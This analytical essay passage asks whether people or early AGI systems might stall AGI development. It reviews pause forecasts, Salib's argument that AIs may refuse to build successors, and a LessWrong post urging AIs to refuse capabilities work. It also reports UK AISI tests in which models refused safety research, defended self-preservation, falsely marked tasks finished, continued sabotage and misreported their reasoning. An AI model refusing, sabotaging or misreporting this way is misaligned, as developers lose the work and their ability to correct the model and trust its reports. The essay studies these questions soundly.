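Metaculus users forecast a more demanding event in *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024). For the question to resolve yes, one of the three companies had to announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. In January 2025, the median forecast was 4%. The mean was 6.7%, which suggests that a few users gave much higher probabilities. By the end of June, the forecast was 2.5%, from 85 forecasters.

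Manifold copied the question, using the same criteria and promising to follow Metaculus's decision on the outcome. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* showed a price of 12% when the market had 57 traders, and a later copy of the page showed 4% with 59 traders. The approaching deadline may explain part of the fall, but one or two people can also move the price a long way in such a small market.

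Under the criteria, the pause can also be of any length, so even this stricter event could have happened without affecting the arrival of AGI.

A separate Manifold market, *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, had only three traders in May 2026, so its price of 25% is nearly worthless as a forecast. It counts delayed product releases as well as halted training, if a company with a market capitalization over $100 billion or revenue over $50 billion announces them for safety reasons. Anthropic was not listed on a stock exchange until November, so traders could not be sure that a pause by Anthropic in the summer would count.

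### Limits imposed by governments

For a long halt, forecasts about governments matter more than forecasts about companies. Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) put the chance of such a requirement before 2026 at 10% in October 2024, based on forecasts from 43 people. Neither government introduced one.

Traders on Manifold bet on whether the US government would commit to legal restrictions on sufficiently large training runs before 2025, and the market resolved to No. It followed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose one if companies refused.

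In 2023 Metaculus also ran a workshop, AI Pathways, with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Specialists and professional forecasters considered four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI took off and whether companies and countries cooperated or competed. Participants gave a 7% chance to a policy restricting access to models through programming interfaces by 2027. Such a policy would make it harder for outsiders to build self-improving agents from a company's model, but the company could carry on training.

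The 10% covers very different outcomes, because a licence requirement would not by itself have been a stall either. It might have delayed developers by a few months if officials granted licences quickly, but it could have amounted to a halt in the United States if they refused them for years.

The table collects the forecasts that specify an event and a probability.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Condition | Forecasters and date | Probability |
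|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *My AI Opinions* | The US and China agree to a well-designed pause | AI's point of no return | None | Scott Alexander, undated | About 40% |
| *My AI Opinions* | Talks end in such a pause | None given | The US wants a pause today and approaches China | Scott Alexander, undated | 15% |
| Polymarket, reported by 24/7 Wall St. | Anthropic pauses AI training | October 31, 2026 | None | Traders, October 2026 | 40% |
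| Kalshi | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses any AI research or training for safety | January 1, 2027 | None | Traders, June 2026 | 10% to 13% |
| Manifold | A major technology company pauses or limits AI development for safety | January 1, 2027 | None | 3 traders, May 2026 | 25% |
| Metaculus | OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a pause of all training above some size | January 1, 2026 | None | 85 people, June 2025 | 2.5% |
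| Manifold | The same | January 1, 2026 | None | 57 to 59 traders, by May 2025 | 4% to 12% |
| Metaculus | The US or California requires licences to train large models | End of 2025 | None | 43 people, October 2024 | 10% |
| AI Pathways workshop | A policy restricts access to models through programming interfaces | 2027 | No special intervention | Specialists and forecasters, 2023 | 7% |

Each of these events could happen without humans stalling AGI by 2043. The company pauses could be far too short, the laws too weak, and the agreement between the United States and China too late. Averaging their probabilities would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of the chance of a stall.

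### How reliable are these forecasts?

Alexander is fairly confident in large prediction markets. In *Mantic Monday* he discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power. Several thousand people had invested $6 million in it, and he says they had probably reached the most accurate probability possible. He also notes that sports make up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. His confidence in big political markets is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to a market with $4 of trading a day.

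Even large prediction markets can have unclear rules. Polymarket users bet nearly $3 million on when Anthropic would release Claude Mythos. On June 9, shortly after Anthropic released a related model called Fable, Polymarket added a condition that any model officially described as "Mythos-class" would count, Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos* reported. People who had bet on other dates were furious because Fable was much more limited than the model they had expected. An AI pause is harder to define than a product release. In 2023, people who all thought AI was dangerous debated a pause but could not agree on the basics of what "pause" meant, according to Alexander's *Pause For Thought*.

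A distant deadline causes a different problem, because traders have to tie up their money until the market closes. Suppose a contract on a human stall by 2043 costs 40 cents, but a trader is sure the probability is 30%. The trader can bet against a stall for 60 cents and expect to get back 70 cents on average. That profit of about 17% comes to only about 1% a year over 16 years, less than many savings accounts pay. Unless the exchange paid interest, few people would bother to correct the price, so even a serious error could last for years. None of the markets in the table runs past the start of 2027.

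Forecasts can also change what they predict. In the earlier example of a race between two countries, each would halt if it was at least 64% confident that the other would too. A trusted forecast of 70% could lead both to halt, while one of 40% could lead both to continue, and either forecast would then look accurate. A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true. For instance, if forecasters give regulation a high chance, companies may adopt safety measures that make officials see less need for a law. Alexander nervously supports campaigns for a pause, and may hope that his 40% forecast encourages people to work for one.

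The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is its Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A score of 0 is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The 2.5% forecast of a large training pause before 2026 scored 0.0006, since Nolan's account implies that no leading developer had revealed such a pause before OpenAI did in 2026. The 10% forecast on licences scored 0.01. If OpenAI's two-week pause counts under Kalshi's terms, the 10% price in June 2026 scored 0.81.

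The average of the three scores is 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% every time would give. But nearly all of that comes from one event, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see events they gave a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Three questions are far too few to tell bad judgement from bad luck. The results are consistent, though, with forecasters being right to doubt that governments would act quickly but too slow to expect companies to interrupt their own work.

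Short deadlines explain some of this success. Metaculus's 2.5% forecast in June 2025 covered only the next six months. At the same rate, the chance of a large training pause by the end of 2026 would have been about 7%. In September 2026, less than nine months after the deadline, OpenAI announced that it was stopping training with tools for all its most capable models, which is close to what the question described. Forecasters can be right that nothing will happen this year and still be badly wrong about next year, so the accurate forecasts of 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about the 16 years before 2043.

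## Would early AGI systems slow the building of their successors?

Forecasters have focused on what people will do, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also gave a 10% chance that early AGIs will stall development if humans haven't already done so. We can judge that figure only from arguments about the goals such systems would have and from tests of existing models.

Early AGI systems could stall the building of their successors by advising against it, refusing to help or obstructing the work. Advice works only if people follow it. Refusal works only if developers need the system and can't change its behaviour. Obstruction, such as secretly doing the work badly or interfering with other people's research, doesn't require anyone's consent. But to cause a long delay, it would have to go unnoticed for years and affect every developer near the lead.

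Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect even expensive AGIs to arrive not long before 2043. Those systems would therefore have little time to start stalling development, but even a short stall might delay it past that year.

### Why a successor might threaten its maker

Writers on existential risk often assume that a capable AI would improve itself if it could, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Peter Salib, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), argues that these writers' own reasons for fearing AI should make an AI wary of a more capable one. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes three premises from them:

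- A highly intelligent system can have any goal.
- Systems with very different goals will still tend to want power, resources and their own survival.
- Alignment is hard.

None of the premises requires the maker to be human. Salib writes about what AIs fear and want, but he says readers can take these words as metaphors. His argument requires only that AIs act as if they had fears and wants.

He imagines an AI that makes paperclips and is considering building a more capable system. If it tells the new system to collect steel, the new system may dismantle the old one's hardware. If it gives the new system a copy of its own goal, the two may become rivals, because under a goal such as "make as many paperclips as you can", each counts only the paperclips it makes itself.

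The old system could avoid this rivalry by having both systems serve one shared objective. But an AI may not learn the objective that its training rewards, and may instead learn to value something that merely correlated with the reward, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. The paperclip AI might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor might find that casting is more efficient and learn to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips but use up metal that the first AI wanted to bend.

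Salib describes an experiment in which this kind of failure occurred. Researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual environment, rewarding it for each chest it opened but not for collecting keys. There were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. They then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, and it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

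An AI may be able to copy the objective that its developers wrote, but the goals it acquired are spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Changing its own code instead of building a separate system wouldn't solve the problem, because the changed system might have different goals.

An AGI that builds a successor also risks being shut down, since developers who have a better model are likely to stop paying to run the old one. Salib allows, however, that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a system that shared its highest priorities.

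His argument works best for an AI with lasting goals that differ from its developers' goals. An AGI that simply did what its developers asked would build a successor if they asked for one. An AGI that cared about people might warn them for their own sake, one of the possibilities Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind.

An early AGI would find it hard to stall development by advising people to stop. People have most reason to trust an aligned AGI, but if developers have learned to make one, there is less reason to stop. A misaligned AGI has a stronger motive to seek a halt, but people would have good reason to distrust its advice.

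Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had already reached a narrower conclusion with an economic model. He imagines an economy in which the strong simply take what they want from the weak. People's strength, *s*, ranges from 0 to 1, and a person of strength *s* owns *f(s)* in resources. A paperclip AI starts with no strength. It can raise its strength to *y* at a cost of *c(y)* and take everything that weaker people own, which leaves it with:

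∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI benefits from more strength as long as the next person's resources, *f(y)*, exceed the extra cost of overpowering them, *c′(y)*. Suppose everyone owns the same amount, so *f* is always 1. If the total cost, *c(y)*, is *y²*, the AI stops at a strength of 0.5, after taking everything from the weaker half of the population. If the total cost is only *y²/4*, it takes everything from everyone.

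Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs that have specific goals of their own, and that it needs power-gathering abilities to become more powerful. The paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on an AI that specializes in gathering power. That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI, would want something different and would have a use for the paperclip AI's metal. The paperclip AI would end up making no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on.

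In the model, the AGI does switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they can't seize its resources. The model therefore predicts that an AGI would hold back from seeking power, but not from research. This is weak support for an AI stall, since an AGI that used better and better research AIs could speed up AI development.

Salib considers Gans's assumptions debatable, including the assumption that an AI can't solve alignment. Gans discusses this possible objection and asks whether the paperclip AI could design a specialist that hands over whatever it seizes. He doubts it, because the specialist could never be sure that its job was finished and would keep gathering power instead of switching itself off. But Gans's paper, published in *AI & Society* in 2026, leaves open whether an AI could improve itself directly and still keep its original goals. If it could, his reason for expecting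 restraint would no longer hold.

People might also build systems that an AI would not build. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, a short version of Gans's argument, concludes that the greater risk is a person who gives an AI the goal of acquiring power.

### When an AI would hold back

In Salib's account, an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving AI, recognising that an improved AI could threaten it, and aligning an improved AI with its own goals. The table shows the six possible orders and how dangerous Salib initially considers each one for humanity.

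| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| **Recognise, improve, align** | **Waits until it can both improve and align** | **Low** |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
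| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Only the orders that end with "align" can produce an AI stall. In the fourth row, the AI also waits, but by the time it is able to build a better system, it already knows how to make that system safe for itself. It never turns down work that it could have done. The length of a voluntary halt is:

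date it can align a successor − date it can both improve AI and recognise the risk

Suppose an AI recognises the risk in 2030, becomes able to improve AI at the start of 2032 and can align a successor at the start of 2035. It has a reason to hold back for three years. If it can instead align a successor by mid-2032, it has a reason to hold back for only six months.

Salib thinks "recognise, improve, align" is by far the most likely order, because AIs will probably acquire easier abilities first. To recognise the danger, an AI must understand, roughly, that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them differently. To improve itself on purpose, it must also be an expert in machine learning. Alignment is probably harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is also aligned. Similarly, most people can follow the argument that AI might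 be dangerous, a small number can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

Salib also argues that most of the other orders are less alarming than they look. If alignment were easier than improving AI, human researchers would probably solve it soon. If AIs learned to align successors before they could recognise the danger, alignment would have to happen more or less by accident, perhaps because intelligent systems naturally come to share certain values. That would also be good news if those values resembled human ones. He remains worried about the order that begins with "improve, recognise", because the AI could become very capable before it stops.

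An AI system that recognises the risk may still not act on it. Salib reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he was writing, could readily explain the argument, including why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one. This is evidence of what GPT-4 could say, but not of whether it would refuse to build its successor, because it had no opportunity to do so.

An AI can also help people improve AI without recognising any danger. Salib's argument excludes narrow systems that people use as tools for AI research, although he calls them a serious danger. This leaves out much of what is happening now, because existing models already do a lot of useful work on their successors, whether or not they could explain why they should refuse.

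Salib predicts that progress will plateau for a time when AIs reach roughly the level of an average human, "at least if AIs have their way". In Salib's view, these AIs would understand the danger of building more capable successors but be unable to remove it, and people would have a fair chance of solving alignment first. The prediction concerns systems that can do every kind of intellectual work as well as an average person, so the fast progress of 2026 doesn't refute it. But progress was speeding up as models became more useful for research, and Salib acknowledges that people could push AI past human level without the AIs' consent.

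A plateau near human level could delay only transformative AGI, since AGI in the usual sense would already exist.

### Ways to improve without changing goals

Transformative AGI may only require a system as intelligent as the first AGI but cheap enough to use at scale. An early AGI that feared a smarter successor could still help design cheaper chips, build power stations and make robots. A copy of it running on cheaper hardware would have the same goals, so the main reason Salib gives for an AGI to hold back would barely apply.

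Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively low-risk way for an AI to improve. But he argues that the AI would have to take many physical steps, perhaps including building a chip factory, and that people might notice and stop it. This argument is reasonable if the AI is acting against people's wishes, but weak when companies want faster chips and are paying for the factories themselves.

He also suggests that speed alone might change an AI's priorities. A simulated human brain running very fast would find ordinary life extremely slow, and might come to want different things from the person it was copied from. Something similar could happen to an AI, but this threat is much less definite than the one posed by a new system with newly trained goals.

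An AI could also do more by running many copies of itself. Salib objects that copies may be rivals if each one's goal refers to itself, and that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways their members don't want. But developers normally decide how many copies to run, so an AGI that disliked having copies would have to refuse ordinary work as well as AI research.

Some people think that an AI could safely go further and make itself more intelligent. In the comments on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader guesses that the first AI as good at research as a top human would find acceptable ways to do this fairly easily. It could study and rerun the program that produced it, or choose what to learn next, as people do, and change gradually. The methods that produced it would, by definition, have worked for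 a system of its kind.

Another commenter points out that alignment might be only slightly too hard for human researchers. In that case, a slightly more intelligent machine could solve it, and the voluntary halt would be short.

Salib would reply to both that an AI can't read its own acquired goals any better than people can. That makes it hard for the AI to be certain how a change would affect its goals, but it might not need to be. It could make a small change, test the result many times and go back to the earlier version if it disliked what it saw. This would be risky if the changed system hid its new goals, but an AI might take the risk if the alternative was to let its developers train a successor without regard for its goals.

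An AI's caution about building a successor may also depend on its goals. A simple goal, such as making paperclips, is probably easier to check for in a successor than a complicated set of humanlike values. If so, the systems people have most reason to fear could be among the least reluctant to build successors.

### Would rival AIs stop together?

Companies keep developing AI partly because they expect their competitors to continue, and an early AGI might reason the same way. One commenter on the LessWrong post imagines an AGI concluding that if it refuses to build its successor, another company's AI will build one anyway. The commenter adds that developers will favour AIs whose beliefs make them productive, including the belief that present methods are good enough to align a successor.

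A second commenter replies that people race largely because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that more capable AIs should be able to settle such questions and then coordinate better. This is plausible, but it supports the case for an AI stall only if the danger turns out to be large. If AIs found that the danger was small, they would have less reason to stop than people do now.

Salib offers other reasons to think AIs could cooperate better than humans. They might let one another inspect their code, so each could check what the others would do. An exact copy of a system could predict that system's choices by considering its own. There might also be very few AIs able to improve AI, and the first would have no others to coordinate with. Salib suggests that such AIs might even go beyond refusing to improve AI and work together to hinder human researchers.

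These advantages are smaller than they seem. Salib notes that inspecting another AI's code is useful only if one can understand it, which may require a breakthrough in interpreting AI systems. Copies of one model can predict one another easily, but a stall requires models from different companies to stop building successors. The first system also probably wouldn't be alone for long, since the leading companies are at nearly the same stage.

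As with restraint by rival countries, AI systems from different companies are more likely to all refuse to work on their successors if their decisions are linked. Companies train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text, so the models may well reason alike, but that also makes it more likely that they will all agree to do the work.

A few stories about AIs refusing come from war games, exercises in which people play the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. Participants described three in the comments on the LessWrong post:

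- In one game, all the AIs were misaligned. They refused to begin a rapid cycle of self-improvement because they did not think they could control the superintelligences that would result.
- In a game based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, the Trump administration had taken over an American AI company. The company's AI refused to improve AI capabilities further until people it trusted were in charge, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress.
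- In a third game, an AGI that was secretly aligned told its Western users that it was deliberately underperforming. The other players assumed that it was misaligned, but its player later explained that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

The first story follows Salib's argument almost exactly. But people played all these AIs, so the games are evidence about what people can imagine AIs doing. The accounts are also anecdotes, and participants are more likely to retell a game in which something surprising happened. One participant didn't consider their group's game realistic, because it started with an optimistic mix of AI values.

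The game based on *AI 2027* suggests a possibility that Salib's account leaves out. An AGI might bargain with its developers by refusing to work until they met its demands. The length of this pause would depend on how much the AGI asked for.

### Can developers overrule a refusal?

The LessWrong post is addressed largely to future AI systems. It argues that an AI working on more capable AI is building its own replacement rather than improving itself, and that the company will shape the replacement to its own purposes and then discard the old model. It adds that even an AI that cared nothing for people should worry about an uncontrolled race, because relentless competition could leave AIs almost as badly off as humans. The post therefore urges AIs to refuse any research that is not overwhelmingly about safety.

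The post concedes that the argument may change nothing, because developers control an AI system's environment. If the system refuses to do the work, they can punish the refusal or keep trying until they have a version that does it.

Retraining might not always succeed. One commenter argues that an AI able to tell training from real work could learn to comply only in training. Another worries that developers might not need to change the AI's mind. Researchers are developing methods of getting good work out of a system that would rather hold back, and an irresponsible company could use them to overcome a refusal.

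If a model refuses, developers could also return to the last one that did as they asked. They would lose only the progress made between the two models, which may be a few months' worth. They would lose much more if every recent model refused, or if a model hid its objections until it had become indispensable.

An AI that expects its developers to overrule it has less reason to refuse in the first place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gives a value of 100 to a successor that shares its goals, 0 to one that does not, and 40 to a halt with no successor. If it builds the successor itself, there is a 30% chance that the successor shares its goals, so building is worth 30. If it refuses, its developers have a chance *r* of getting a successor built anyway, and that successor has only a 10% chance of sharing its goals. Refusing is worth:

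40 × (1 − r) + 10 × r

This is more than 30 only if *r* is below one third. When developers can easily replace the AI, it does better by taking part in the work and trying to influence the result. An AI could therefore have the motive Salib describes and still not refuse.

Advice avoids some of these problems, because people who are persuaded by it don't look for a way around it. But another commenter finds it hard to imagine AI companies listening to an automated AI researcher that told them to pause. The best arguments might be too difficult for people to follow, the staff would badly want to continue, and their leaders would press them to train the objections out of the model.

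These obstacles are serious, but an AGI could offer evidence as well as an opinion. It might design an experiment that people could repeat, or find a flaw in a safety technique that its developers could verify. AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026 after seeing what their models had done, although those models weren't trying to cause a halt.

One company's AGI would still have to influence that company's competitors. Chinese and American officials would each have good reason to distrust the other country's AGI if it told them to stop AGI development. The advice would be much more persuasive if systems from rival countries gave it independently and could support it with the same evidence.

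### What existing models do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how models behave when they appear to be working as research assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) covers OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The researchers were looking for sabotage of safety research, but they also recorded how often the models refused to help.

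A second AI played the human user and made up the results of the tested model's commands. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model worked alone or with a user, and whether the research would change the tested model or a different one. Some tasks aimed to make a model safer, for example by reducing its tendency to preserve itself. Others had ordinary aims, such as improving its mathematics or correcting errors in its tool use.

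Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research, but refused the ordinary research much less often. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 rarely refused either kind. An AI that wanted to slow the building of its successors would refuse to make them more capable, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 objected mainly to making AI less independent.

The tests also bear on Salib's argument. If the models had feared replacement, they should have refused more often when the research would change the tested model itself. Overall, this made no difference to how often they refused. The comparison is imperfect, because a model might expect any new system to replace it, but it is the closest test of his prediction in actual systems, and it doesn't support it.

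The models gave mixed reasons. They sometimes wrote that self-preservation could be legitimate, or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. At other times they objected to an AI taking part in its own training, or changing models in public use, without proper human approval. Developers could meet this last objection by giving approval, so it would do little to stall AGI development.

Many of the refusals were not firm either. The early Opus 4.5 refused less often when it could reason before answering, because it sometimes considered refusing and then decided it was overthinking. When Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 worked alone, they often marked a task as finished without attempting it. Sometimes they did the work after two or three automatic messages told them to continue.

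Sonnet 4.5 also refused two requests from Souly and colleagues during their own work. It declined to reformat text describing the test scenarios on the grounds that this would assist research involving deception or harmful capabilities. It also declined to help edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. After a researcher wrote a page of questions and answers explaining why the editing project was important, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help, but the early Opus 4.5 still refused.

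UK AISI later tested newer Claude models on a larger set of 297 scenarios. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with safety research. AISI doesn't explain the change, and the new tests differed from the old ones. But if Anthropic's training caused the change, it removed most of these refusals within a few model generations. That would be good evidence that developers can overcome open refusal, at least in systems that are not yet AGI.

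Neither round of tests found a model that sabotaged research on its own initiative. Automated judges flagged some cases, but the human reviewers attributed those they checked to mistakes by the judges.

In a further test, UK AISI gave models a record of earlier work in which someone appeared to have begun sabotaging the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning differed from what it told users in 65% of those cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For example, a model might reason about sabotage but describe its work as harmless. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's own account to tell whether it is obstructing them.

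This is only slight evidence that AIs might obstruct the building of their successors, because the models were continuing sabotage they hadn't started, and its target was safety research. Damage to safety research slows development if a company insists on solving safety problems before it continues. Otherwise, it may make the successor less safe without delaying it.

A model might also behave better because it knows it is being tested. In the earlier round, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the early Opus 4.5. When AISI asked the newer models directly, all of them could reliably tell its scenarios from real use. A system that intended to obstruct research only when it would not be caught could have passed every test.

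Asking models whether they would support a pause would reveal even less about what they would do. A model can argue well for stopping because it has read many such arguments, and then carry on with its next task. Refusals in a realistic simulation are better evidence. What models do in actual research is better still, and so far their research has made AI development faster.

### How long a refusal would have to last

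If early AGIs refused to work on their successors, human researchers could carry on more slowly. Suppose that AI help makes research *k* times as fast and that AIs refuse to help for *t* years. The delay is:

t × (1 − 1/k)

The table shows how often such a delay would push transformative AGI past 2043, using the same illustrative spread of arrival dates as before. It assumes that the refusal ends before transformative AGI arrives and that developers get no help from older models.

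| Length of refusal | AI doubles the speed of research | AI makes research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5% | 3% |
| 1 year | 6% | 11% |
| 5 years | 30% | 54% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 10% estimate is hard to reach with short refusals. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a one-year refusal would have to be about 93% likely to reach 10%. If AI only doubles the speed, even a guaranteed one-year refusal gives only 6%. A five-year refusal would have to be about 19% likely with the tenfold speedup and 33% with the doubling.

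A refusal could last five years only if early AGIs had a lasting motive for it, and the systems at all the leading companies either shared that motive or could not replace one another. Retraining would have to fail for years, and older models would have to be poor substitutes. The AGIs would also have to remain unable to align a successor, or they would lose their main reason to refuse. Existing models meet none of these conditions, although early AGIs may differ from them in important ways.

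Obstruction could work without the developers' consent, but it would have to last about as long, and each failed experiment would give the developers another chance to discover it.

An early AGI seems most likely to cause a long stall by advising people to stop development, because people who accepted that advice would stop trying to replace or retrain the system. But they would also have to keep other countries from continuing, so the AGI would need to persuade governments to enforce the halt.
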